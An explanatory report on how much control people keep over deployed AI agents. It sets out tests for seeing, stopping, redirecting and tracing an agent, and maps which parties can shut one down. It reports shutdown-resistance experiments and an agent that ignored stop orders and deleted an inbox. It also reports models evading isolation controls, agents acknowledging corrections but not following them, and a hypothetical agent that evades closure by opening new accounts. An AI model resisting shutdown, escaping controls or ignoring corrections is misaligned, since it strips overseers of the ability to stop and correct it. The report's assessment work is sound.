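# Degrees of Human Control over Deployed AI Agents

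## AI agents, the people behind them, and four ways control weakens

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, with little step-by-step instruction. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and reset passwords, and individuals use them to sort mail and book travel. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent keeps working by itself. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs something from a person.

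Because an AI agent keeps acting on its own, someone has to be able to monitor and stop it, and someone has to be responsible for it. Those people can gradually become less involved, or the agent can escape their control.

### The parts of an agent

The central part of an AI agent is a trained model, a very large collection of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which on its own mostly turns text into more text. The developer of a commercial model usually keeps the weights on machines it controls. Customers send text to it over the internet with an API key, a long password that identifies the account to charge. Other developers publish their weights, so an agent can use a copy on a local machine, as *MalTool* (2026), a paper on malicious tools for agents, points out.

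The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, does the rest. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps track of its progress, resumes work and affects things outside itself. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails the model works under. In one turn of the loop, the harness typically sends the model its instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness then runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model.

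In Anthropic's example, an employee asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, and files the claims one after another until the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it stops and asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If the employee agrees, it carries on.

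An agent's tools determine what it can change in the world. Without them, the model could read the receipt but not file it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how much it decides for itself how to do a task). For example, an agent with permission to read every file but write to none can be highly autonomous without being able to change anything.

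Memory, credentials and money keep an agent going from one day to the next. Memory holds information such as a user's preferences and summaries of earlier work. Credentials are the usernames, passwords and keys that let the agent into other services on somebody's behalf. Both are often stored on disk as ordinary files, and *MalTool* warns that a tool installed for the agent can inherit access to them. Money may come from a company card, a prepaid balance with the model's developer or a cryptocurrency wallet.

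Money matters a good deal for control, though neither Anthropic nor IMDA lists it as a separate component of an agent. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the ordinary agent as bound to a sponsor who supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment. If the sponsor shuts down the process or revokes the credentials, the agent stops.

These parts rarely sit in one place or under one party's control. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which a cloud company runs the machine, a model company controls the model, toolmakers offer their own services, and the application's owner brings the code and data. So there is usually more than one correct answer to the question of who is behind an agent.

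### Who is who in one deployment

At a hypothetical joinery firm with eleven staff, the bookkeeper rents a small server, installs a ready-made agent program on it, and gives the agent a mailbox, logins for three suppliers' web shops and a payment card with a monthly limit of £2,000. The program calls a commercial model. At six each morning the agent reads the stock sheet, compares prices for whatever is running low and places the orders. During the day the workshop foreman can message it to say that the hinges have run out.

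The *developer* is the company that trained the model and, in this case, also serves it. The *operator* is the firm, because the firm, through its bookkeeper, started the agent and gave it its task, accounts and permissions. A *host* is whoever supplies the machines. There are two hosts here, because the server company runs the agent's software and the developer (or a data centre it rents from) runs the model. The foreman is a *user*. He asks for things and reads the answers, but he cannot change what the agent is allowed to do. The *owner* is the person or organisation entitled to direct the agent and answerable for what it does, which is again the firm. The owner and operator are usually the same, but if the firm paid a contractor to set up and run the agent, the contractor would be the operator and the firm would still be the owner.

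Official documents divide the roles slightly differently. IMDA splits the supply side into model developers, platform providers, makers of the finished application and suppliers of tools. It calls the organisation that puts the agent to work the "deployer", which means nearly the same as "operator". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) takes the same word from the EU's AI Act, where a deployer uses a system under its own authority and a provider develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service.

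The split matters because each party can do different things. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), assigns each party a separate role in making an agent identifiable. Model developers vouch for where the model came from, and agent developers build the system that issues credentials. Deployers manage those credentials over their lifetime. Cloud platforms tie them to one running environment so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere.

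Sometimes one person holds nearly every role. According to Axios' *The bot population bomb*, people typically run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on their own computers, and it calls on bigger models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Someone who runs it at home is the operator, owner, user and host of the software, but not the developer or the host of the model.

### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

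The joinery's bookkeeper can supervise the agent by approving each order before it goes out, by watching the agent prepare orders and stepping in when one looks wrong, or by reading the week's orders on Friday, after the timber has been delivered.

On a day when she is ill, the firm buys nothing if the agent needs her approval, but every order still goes out if she only monitors or reviews. Baum and Laux make the same distinction by calling the approver a gate and the monitor a switch. The process can't produce a decision without the approver, but it can run without the monitor, who is able to redirect it. They count later review as a delayed switch that can change only what the system does next. Tutors did this kind of review in the 2026 study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, reading transcripts of students' conversations with an AI and giving feedback on its answers.

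Monitoring can be delayed without becoming review. Suppose the morning's orders wait in a queue, and each goes out at five unless the bookkeeper cancels it. Even if she doesn't look until half past four, she is still monitoring, because she can act before the orders take effect. Baum and Laux also recognise control exercised in advance by setting limits, such as the £2,000 limit on the card. A limit works when nobody is watching, but it doesn't stop bad orders that fall within it.

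Approval is the strictest arrangement on paper, but in practice a good deal depends on what the approver sees. Anthropic found that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests, so its coding product can show a whole plan for approval at the start and let the user interrupt later. This demands less attention, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in carrying it out. The bookkeeper who agrees to "reorder hinges from the cheapest supplier" will not see that the agent has entered 4,000 instead of 400. IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers refuse and how fast they answer, since few refusals and very quick answers may mean that they are approving everything without checking. A bookkeeper who always clicks "yes" within two seconds is still a gate by Baum and Laux's definition,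 but she adds very little control.

Control also depends on who receives an agent's request for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that agents now ask their own users for approval, which blurs the line between the person who wants the job done and the person who is supposed to check it. An internal IT agent at Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, shows both this blurring and a way to limit it. For simple, reversible requests such as password resets, about 60% of the total, the employee who made the request confirms the fix without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, a qualified engineer must sign off before the agent acts. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Supervision of a single agent can therefore range from close to almost none, depending on the action.

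An approval rule is also less reliable when it is only written in the agent's instructions and not enforced by software. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before acting. This worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent lost the instruction and deleted everything, and Yue had to run to the computer. No software control blocked the deletion. IMDA's advice for OpenClaw is to enforce approval through system controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

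### Four conditions

Control over an agent can weaken in four ways that need separate names.

- An **unsupervised agent** has a known and reachable owner who does not check its actions as they happen. The joinery's agent places orders all week and the bookkeeper reads the list on Friday.
- An **unwatched agent** has an owner on paper, but nobody is monitoring it and the owner may have forgotten it. The bookkeeper leaves, the firm moves its buying to a wholesaler, and the agent goes on asking the old suppliers for quotes at six every morning while the server fee disappears among the other bills.
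- An **ownerless agent** is one that no person or organisation is entitled to direct or answers for. An anonymous group sets up an agent that publishes tide times and pays for its server from a wallet that readers top up; the group breaks up and nobody takes over.
- An **evading agent** acts so that people cannot see, stop, redirect or trace it. The bookkeeper closes the purchasing agent's mailbox, and the agent opens another one elsewhere, gives the suppliers the new address and keeps ordering.

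Unsupervised, unwatched and ownerless describe the people behind an agent, while evading describes the agent's own conduct, so the four conditions do not form a single scale from safe to dangerous. An agent with a known owner can evade control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's own models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal tests. The tide-table agent has no owner, but it may break no law and do no harm. The conditions can also combine. If the joinery's forgotten agent started opening new mailboxes, it would be both unwatched and evading, and it might be months before anyone noticed.

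An agent can also be unsupervised without being neglected. IMDA's ordinary levels of human involvement include one in which the agent needs no approval and people may audit its actions afterwards. IMDA also accepts that continuous oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale. The Friday reading may be enough for the joinery.

When an agent becomes unwatched, nobody does the Friday reading any more, but the agent keeps its permissions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports that dormant agents keep their credentials and their access to company systems. Singapore AISI raises the related problem of agents that outlive the session in which a user authorised them. It asks organisations to decide whether the credentials should expire, pass to someone else or need fresh authorisation.

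An unwatched agent can also lose its owner without anyone noticing. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) imagines agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, whose owners die, lose their keys or belong to an online collective that falls apart as its members lose interest. The blockchain doesn't record the change, and the agent keeps running and making payments from its wallet. The paper is speculative design, so it cannot show how often this happens, and an ordinary agent without an owner would usually stop once its bills went unpaid. Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for one that could pay for and sustain its own operation without continuing human participation. Such an agent might keep running after its operator lost interest or disappeared.

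Yue's agent fits under none of the last three headings. It had an attentive owner, and by her account it lost an instruction, which is a damaging fault but different from working around the person who gave it. News coverage seldom distinguishes such cases. Cawley (2026), in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, applies "rogue" to agents that firms run themselves and that affected their business or customers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, applies it to agents that left hidden messages on other people's websites, though everyone knew whose agents those were too.

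Anyone who has to deal with a particular agent therefore needs to find out who can see, stop, redirect and trace it, and who answers for it. They also need to decide which of the four conditions to call "rogue".

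## How to check control: seeing, stopping, redirecting and tracing an agent

Most writing about losing control of AI leaves the word "control" undefined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that someone is in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count.

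They call whoever sets the goal the *entity*, and whatever the entity uses to reach it the *system*. At the joinery from the previous section, the entity is the firm, and its goal is to keep the workshop stocked with hinges without overspending. The purchasing agent is one part of the system, along with the bookkeeper, the stock sheet and the payment card.

To be in control, an entity must be able to set goals and change them when they fail or circumstances change. A firm that moves its buying to a wholesaler but can't get its agent to drop the old suppliers has lost some of that ability. The system also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which repeats because the surroundings keep changing.

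The third requirement is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call *requisite variety*, after the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, as does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Only capacity that the system will actually use counts, so a bookkeeper who can cancel any order has very little if her boss has forbidden her to bother the suppliers.

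Finally, the goals of any subsystems must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole system. An agent that seeks the lowest price per hinge works against the firm if the cheap hinges break. But the rules that enforce alignment usually limit how a subsystem can respond to surprises.

Control depends on who holds it and at what level. A delivery company can control when its parcels arrive without controlling how each driver takes a corner. Similarly, the bookkeeper may no longer control which supplier the agent uses, while the firm still controls its budget through the card's limit. Before testing, an assessor should write down whose control over which goal is being assessed. The assessor will be measuring a degree of control, since Chin and colleagues hold that nobody ever has absolute control.

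Their definition is deliberately wide. By this standard, a firm that runs out of hinges because of a lorry strike has lost some control, however obedient its agent. Observability, interruptibility, steerability and attributability are narrower measures for judging a particular agent. Observability corresponds to the sensing part of the loop. Interruptibility and steerability are two kinds of intervention, and steerability also covers the re-setting of goals. Attributability has no real counterpart among the four requirements, because Chin and colleagues start from a known entity, while someone who receives a strange email from an agent has to start from the email and trace who is behind it.

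### Seeing what the agent does

Observability is how much of an agent's activity a responsible person can see, and how soon. Tests work best when they start with records the agent did not write, such as card statements, suppliers' confirmations and the mail server's list of sent messages. The assessor samples actions from these records, looks for each one in the agent's log, and finds out who read the entry and when. The measure is the share of sampled actions that were logged and read, along with the delay between each action and its reading.

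The test is misleading if it checks only the log, because a complete log that nobody opens would score 100%. Approvals are also weak evidence that anyone read what the agent did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that the company's coding agent was working by itself for longer stretches. According to The Decoder, the study found that new users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users allow more autonomy as they gain experience. Automatic approvals don't show that anybody looked, but a person can still watch such a session, so the 20% can't be taken as the share of sessions that went unread.

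How users respond to an agent's output is better evidence that they read it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Users pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns, so they evidently read a good deal of it. They interrupted the agent while it was working in only 4.5% of turns. Most turns are short, but about one in a thousand lasts almost an hour or longer. If the developer steps away during one of these, the agent can still be stopped, but nobody is watching it.

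### Stopping it

Summer Yue, by contrast, could see what her agent was doing but could not stop it from where she was. In screenshots she posted, which Willison (2026) describes, the OpenClaw agent reported each command to her phone as it ran, including one labelled a "nuclear option" that would bin everything in her inbox older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. She pleaded with it and ordered it to stop (Krebs on Security, 2026). It continued until she killed all the processes on the machine, as she later told the agent in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

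Her two ways of stopping the agent worked differently. Killing a process ends the program regardless of how the model responds, whereas a message only adds text to what the model reads. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that even a firm instruction is just one more consideration for the model to weigh. Interruptibility, meaning how reliably and quickly someone can stop the agent, therefore needs a separate test for each route, whether chat, server or payment card. The assessor triggers a stop at several unannounced points in real work and measures the time until the agent's last effect on the outside world. The slowest result matters as much as the typical one. A reply of "stopping now" proves little, because orders may already be in a queue and a timer may restart the agent the next morning.

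Researchers have mostly tested the message route. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the largest experiment, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a notice told the model that the next request would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message told models to allow the shutdown, the rate dropped to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown had priority over everything else.

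The main objection is that such an experiment measures how a model responds to confusing instructions, since the same user has asked for both the answers and the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, using a similar set-up and 1,000 runs per condition. With the original instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the command that would shut it down in only 7% of runs. The other 93% were not all sabotage, because any other action counted as non-compliance, even a harmless look around the folder. Warning the model that a shutdown might come and telling it to comply raised the figure to 84%. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took precedence and that the model should keep running the command, it complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace it. The clarified wording also worked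 on o3 and o4-mini.

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small one-week replication, found the same pattern. The model o4-mini bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Schlatter's prompts and in none of 100 runs with DeepMind-style prompts.

One critic replied under the DeepMind post that the model may infer that staying on helps it finish the task, but give more weight to an explicit order. The critic thinks this explains the results better than ambiguous instructions do. If so, each new situation would need its own explicit order. Thorstad is unconvinced that the experiments show much about catastrophic risk, since they involved one harmless task and the persistent resistance came largely from one model.

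This dispute matters less than it may seem to someone assessing a deployed agent, because real owners often write ambiguous instructions and the assessor needs to know how the agent responds to a stop order under them. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If the instructions are at fault, a clearer sentence may fix the problem, though Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

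The newest test addresses a different ambiguity, whether the order is genuine. An agent that reads web pages and files may encounter text that an outsider has planted and disguised as an instruction, which it should ignore. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a stop request into recorded work from two programming benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2) and from SWE-chat, and let the model check a digital signature before it answered. Seven models, six wordings, ten insertion points and 150 tasks or sessions made 63,000 trials. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on the SWE-chat sessions.

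They also ran the benchmark tasks with plain, unsigned requests, and planted fake ones in files and query results for the model to find. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 show how hard it is to get both things right:

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
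| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 scores badly in the middle column and very well in the other two, which suggests that much of its non-compliance was caution about who was giving the orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro stops readily for its owner and almost as readily for a stranger. An assessor who tests only genuine orders would rate it highly and miss that outsiders can switch it off.

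Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure, since 60.8% of those on the SWE-chat sessions came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Some models tried to finish before stopping. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In 77% of the failures without the signature check, the model neither stopped nor refused, and usually kept working, so a monitor that looks only for refusals would miss most of them.

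Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models, acting as judges, rated the benchmark transcripts as almost certainly tests. They gave the SWE-chat transcripts about the same score as transcripts of real use, so the SWE-chat results are the better guide to ordinary work. In those sessions, Qwen failed to comply in 6.1% of trials, Kimi and DeepSeek in just under 2%, and the other four models in none. However, Biyani and colleagues recorded only the model's answer to a request. They did not check whether any process had ended, or whether an agent would try to keep its operator from sending the request.

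### Redirecting it

Steerability is how reliably someone can change what the agent is trying to do while it keeps running. An assessor can test this by correcting the agent during real work and measuring how often it obeys, judging by the finished work rather than the agent's reply. The assessor should also consider what the agent would have done without each correction, because sometimes it was already going to do what it was told.

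*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison in a test of six models on 165 web tasks, such as shopping or managing a code project. About 60% of the way through a task, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 met the final request within 30 further actions in about 55% of tasks, and Mistral Large 3 in about 23%. Success after a correction reflects the correction, because runs that never received the message almost always failed, but many runs succeeded without the message when the user withdrew a condition. Not all the failures reflect disobedience, because a model might have failed some of these tasks even with perfect instructions from the start.

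A correction should also last beyond the task in hand. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 very long transcripts of real coding work, found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction, and turned some of them into 19 new tasks with 29 checks. Six models with no record of the corrections satisfied 31.6% of the checks. A memory system that retrieved past corrections raised that to 42.5%, and putting every rule in front of the model raised it to 55.0%. The figure reached 70.1% only when software compared the agent's work with the rules as the agent worked. In many of the failures, the agent had acknowledged the correction, or even repeated it in its plan, and then not followed it. The easiest way to get this test wrong is therefore to count an acknowledgement as success.

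GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of a model that can be stopped but is hard to steer. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, when it had a signature to check, it failed to stop in at most 0.3% of trials in any setting. Zhou and colleagues gave it the retrieval memory and tested it on new tasks after simulated users had corrected it on earlier ones. On one of their two benchmarks, it still violated 93% of the preferences that applied. Adding checking software cut that to 39%. The two studies used different set-ups and asked for different things, so the gap between their results is only a rough guide, but it isn't safe to assume that a model that stops reliably will also keep following corrections.

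### Tracing what it did

Attributability is how reliably an action can be traced to the agent that took it and to the person or organisation responsible for it. To test this, an assessor who had no part in setting up the agent should start from a single email, payment or file change and try to identify both the agent and its owner, with evidence. The assessor should record how long after the action they identify the owner, and how many attempts fail.

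This test looks too easy when an insider does it. The bookkeeper recognises her own agent's emails at a glance, but a supplier's fraud team would not. Stopping at an account, a key or a server address is also a mistake. Each is only a lead, and the person named on the account may have left the organisation. Records of an agent's identity and of who delegated what to whom can shorten the search if they already exist when it starts.

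An agent can be fully steerable and still untraceable. Suppose five people in an office share one login to an agent that answers customers. Any of them can tell it to offer a refund or change its tone, and it immediately complies. When a customer complains about a promise the agent made, the log records only the shared login, so nobody can tell who gave the instruction. An operator can create the same problem on purpose by using throwaway accounts. The agent obeys the operator completely, but outsiders can't connect it to anyone. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face also went unattributed for a time.

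### A scorecard for the joinery's agent

Suppose the joinery hires an assessor for four weeks. In that time, the agent takes 400 actions that reach the outside world, mostly requests for quotes, orders and messages to suppliers. The firm wants to catch bad orders before the goods leave the warehouse, so the assessor counts an action as seen only if somebody read about it in time.

| Component | Test | Result | Score |
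|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Compare 400 actions in outside records with the log and the bookkeeper's reading | 384 in the log; 312 read by the end of the week; 64 read in time to cancel | 16% |
| Interruptibility | Give 20 stop orders, ten by message and ten through the server | 17 halts within five minutes; the slowest took 11 minutes, after six more orders | 85% |
| Steerability | Give 25 corrections and check the orders that follow | All 25 acknowledged; 22 obeyed that day; 15 still obeyed a week later | 60% |
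| Attributability | Ask a clerk at a supplier to trace 20 orders and messages | Agent and firm both named within a working day in 19 cases | 95% |

All three late halts followed stop messages, because the agent finished its batch before stopping. Stopping it through the server worked every time, but the timer started the agent again at six the next morning until the bookkeeper switched the timer off too.

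The four scores average 64%, which overstates the firm's control over the agent, because 84% of its actions took effect before anybody at the firm knew about them. Averaging lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. In Chin and colleagues' terms, though, the components are parts of one loop, and the bookkeeper can't stop an order she hasn't seen. If seeing and stopping are independent, she would see a bad order in time and halt the agent within five minutes in about 0.16 × 0.85 of cases, or 14 in every 100.

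Now suppose the firm perfects the agent's steerability and attributability but changes nothing else. The average rises to 75%, but the bookkeeper still catches only 14 bad orders in 100. If she reads the orders each morning instead of on Friday, she sees 80% of them in time and catches 68. The choice of measure can also hide the problem. If the assessor had counted everything she read by the end of the week, observability would have scored 78% and the original average would have been about 80%.

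An overall rate can also hide a much higher one within a single component. In Biyani and colleagues' SWE-chat trials, the overall rate of non-compliance was 1.4%, but Qwen failed to comply with a plain "Stop now, please" 18.2% of the time, which is the figure an owner needs if their agent runs on Qwen.

A report on an agent should therefore give all four results, single out the weakest, and describe what that weakness would let the agent do. For the joinery, a score of 16% means up to £2,000 a month spent on the wrong screws, and the firm may decide that it can wait until Friday. The same score would be much more serious for an agent that can change patients' prescriptions.

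## Finding who can stop an agent: developers, operators, hosts and payment services

The joinery's bookkeeper could stop the purchasing agent through its server because she was at work and knew the password. A supplier who wants the same agent stopped on a Saturday morning doesn't have the password, but others may be able to help, because the agent runs on services from outside companies and each company can withdraw its own. A lever is any practical way to change or end what an agent does, such as revoking a key, closing an account or cutting power. A lever map lists an agent's levers and the people who can use them.

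### Drawing up a lever map

Finding who can stop an agent starts with listing everything the agent depends on. This usually means access to a model, a server, accounts with other services, the credentials for those accounts, a network address and money. Most of these appear in bills and configuration files. Switching items off one at a time on a test copy reveals the rest, including things nobody remembers setting up.

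The next step is to record who controls each item and how to reach them at night. Suppliers sometimes keep a means of control that the buyer doesn't know about. In a House of Commons debate of June 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), one MP said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China.

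Then record what each controller can see of the agent, how fast they can act and what else they would disrupt. A map for the joinery might look like this, with times counted from the moment the controller agrees to act:

| What the agent needs | Who can cut it off | What they can see | Time to act | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Bookkeeper, by deleting the API key | The bill and the agent's log | 5 minutes | Nothing |
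| Access to the model | Developer, by refusing the account | Every request and answer | 1 hour | Everything else the firm does with the model |
| Server and network address | Server company | Traffic, processor load and payments | 15 minutes | The firm's website, which shares the machine |
| Domain name | Registrar | Who registered the name | 1 day | The firm's website and all its email |
| Logins for three web shops | Each supplier | Activity in that supplier's shop | 30 minutes | The foreman's own orders |
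| Payment card | Card issuer | Seller, amount and time | 10 minutes | Software subscriptions on the same card |

The map should also show, as a separate figure, how long it would take to reach and convince each controller. The bookkeeper can act on a suspicion, but a server company will want evidence before it cuts off a paying customer.

Finally, check whether the agent could replace what it loses. Suppose its program holds keys for two commercial models and switches to the second if the first stops answering. One developer could cut it off within two hours and the other within 30, counting the time to reach and convince them. The model lever therefore takes 30 hours, because both have to act. If the server company needs five hours and the agent has no spare server, the agent can be running for five hours at most. In general, the time for each dependency is that of its slowest substitute,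 and the time for the whole agent is that of its quickest dependency:

*stopping time = the minimum over dependencies of (the maximum over substitutes of the time to cut each one off)*

This assumes that somebody contacts all the controllers at once. It also ignores orders already in a supplier's queue, which need cancelling separately.

### What each party can do

The **developer** of a commercial model can refuse to serve an account, monitor its requests and the model's answers, or change the model. Refusing service stops the agent from making new decisions, but programs it has already started will keep running. Monitoring lets the developer read every request and answer, although the developer can't tell from the text alone whether an order for 4,000 hinges is a mistake. Changing the model, for instance by training it to refuse a kind of task, takes much longer and affects every customer.

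Governments can also cut off access to a developer's model, though this affects careful users as well as careless ones. Westminster Brief reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, reminded MPs in the June debate that the US government had recently decided to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

The **operator** can revoke credentials or alter the task. Revoking one login is the most precise option because it removes one ability and affects nobody else. But the operator has to find every credential, including backup copies and sessions that stay open after a password change. Altering the task keeps the useful part of the agent running, if the agent follows the new instructions.

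Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, recommend that organisations keep adjusting an agent's authorisation, or withdraw it, depending on how the agent behaves and what risks appear. The joinery could apply this by giving its agent logins that expire every Friday unless the bookkeeper renews them after reading the orders. If everyone forgot about the agent, it could no longer buy anything once the logins expired.

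The **host** can suspend a machine whether or not the agent cooperates. It can usually see traffic and processor load but not what a program is for, and suspending the machine stops everything else running on it. The host can limit the disruption to one customer by suspending a single account instead of shutting down a data centre, which would affect every customer there. Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, according to Competition and Markets Authority figures cited by Onwurah. A host should suspend a machine without wiping it, since the disk may hold the only record of what the agent did.

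**Payment services** can block a card in minutes, but this stops only new charges. An agent with a prepaid balance can keep running until the money runs out. No card issuer can freeze a cryptocurrency wallet, which is one reason self-funded agents are harder to stop.

**Registrars**, the companies that register domain names, can disable the name people use to reach an agent's website or mailbox, but the agent can still send requests from its server. **Platforms** such as web shops and social networks can close an agent's account. They can see what the agent did on their own sites but know little about what it does elsewhere.

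### Commercial models and open weights

If the joinery downloaded openly released weights and ran them on rented machines, instead of calling a commercial model, the map would change:

| Lever | Commercial model | Open weights on rented machines |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse access to the model | Developer, account by account | Disappears, because the operator has a copy |
| Monitor requests | Developer | Disappears for the developer; the operator can keep a log |
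| Change the model | Developer, for all customers | Disappears; the operator can ignore a new version |
| Revoke credentials or alter the task | Operator | Operator |
| Suspend the machine | Server company stops the program but not the model | Server company stops the program and this copy of the model |
| Cut off money | Card issuer stops payments to the developer and the server company | Card issuer stops payments to the server company |
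| Close accounts and names | Platforms and registrars | Platforms and registrars |

When an operator runs its own copy of a model on rented servers, the developer can't stop the agent, and no outsider can read its requests. The hosting company becomes more important, but it can stop only the copy on its own machines, and the operator may have another elsewhere. If the model is large, cutting off money could work faster than it would if the developer ran the model, because large models need powerful machines, which are expensive to rent and often billed by the hour.

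### How several partial levers can fail together

A long list of ways to stop an agent can be falsely reassuring, because every party may have a reason not to use the one it controls. The following case uses the joinery's original map.

At six on a Saturday morning, the agent writes a short script to compare hinge prices and leaves it running. A mistake in the script makes it query all three suppliers' web shops hundreds of times a second. At 6:20 an alarm wakes an engineer at one supplier, and by 6:30 she has blocked the agent's network address. Her shop recovers, but the other two are still slow.

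She emails the only contact she has for the joinery's buying, which turns out to be the agent's own mailbox. The agent thanks her and promises to look into it. She hears nothing more, so at eight she reports the address to the server company, and its complaints desk reads the report at noon. The desk can see that the machine also runs the joinery's website, so it emails the customer and allows 24 hours for a reply. The bookkeeper won't read that email until Monday. At noon on Sunday the desk decides to suspend the machine, and at 12:15 the script stops.

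| Stage | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Saturday 6:00 | Saturday 6:20 | 20 minutes |
| Contact | Saturday 6:20 | Sunday 12:00 | 29 hours 40 minutes |
| Shutdown | Sunday 12:00 | Sunday 12:15 | 15 minutes |

Making contact took 98% of the 30 hours and 15 minutes, so a faster off-switch would have saved very little time. With the bookkeeper's mobile number, the engineer might have reached her by 6:40, and the bookkeeper could have shut down the server by 6:50.

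The engineer noticed the problem but could block the script only at her own shop. The server company could have shut it down completely, but the activity looked like that of a busy customer, and the company hesitated because suspension would also take down a website. The developer had a record of the agent writing the script, but a price-checking script looks harmless. Refusing service wouldn't have stopped the script, since it didn't need the model. Freezing the card wouldn't have helped either, because checking prices costs nothing. If staff at the other two suppliers noticed the slowdown, they could easily have assumed that someone else had reported it.

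Legal reporting deadlines would not have closed this gap. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centres to report major incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 (Figueiredo, 2025, *UK data centers in scope of additional cybersecurity oversight under new bill*), but a host could meet the 24-hour deadline while the agent was still running. A minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) that the reports would go to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and that the duty would cover medium and large third-party data centres and very large ones that companies run for themselves.

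### The UK amendment on emergency shutdown

In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a new clause for the same bill that would have allowed regulations letting the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that a data centre used or deployed. The clause, set out in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), had eleven other sponsors, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs.

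The power was for emergencies only. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system, whether or not it acted autonomously, had caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise of an important computer system. The compromise also had to be reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The joinery's runaway script would have fallen far below that threshold.

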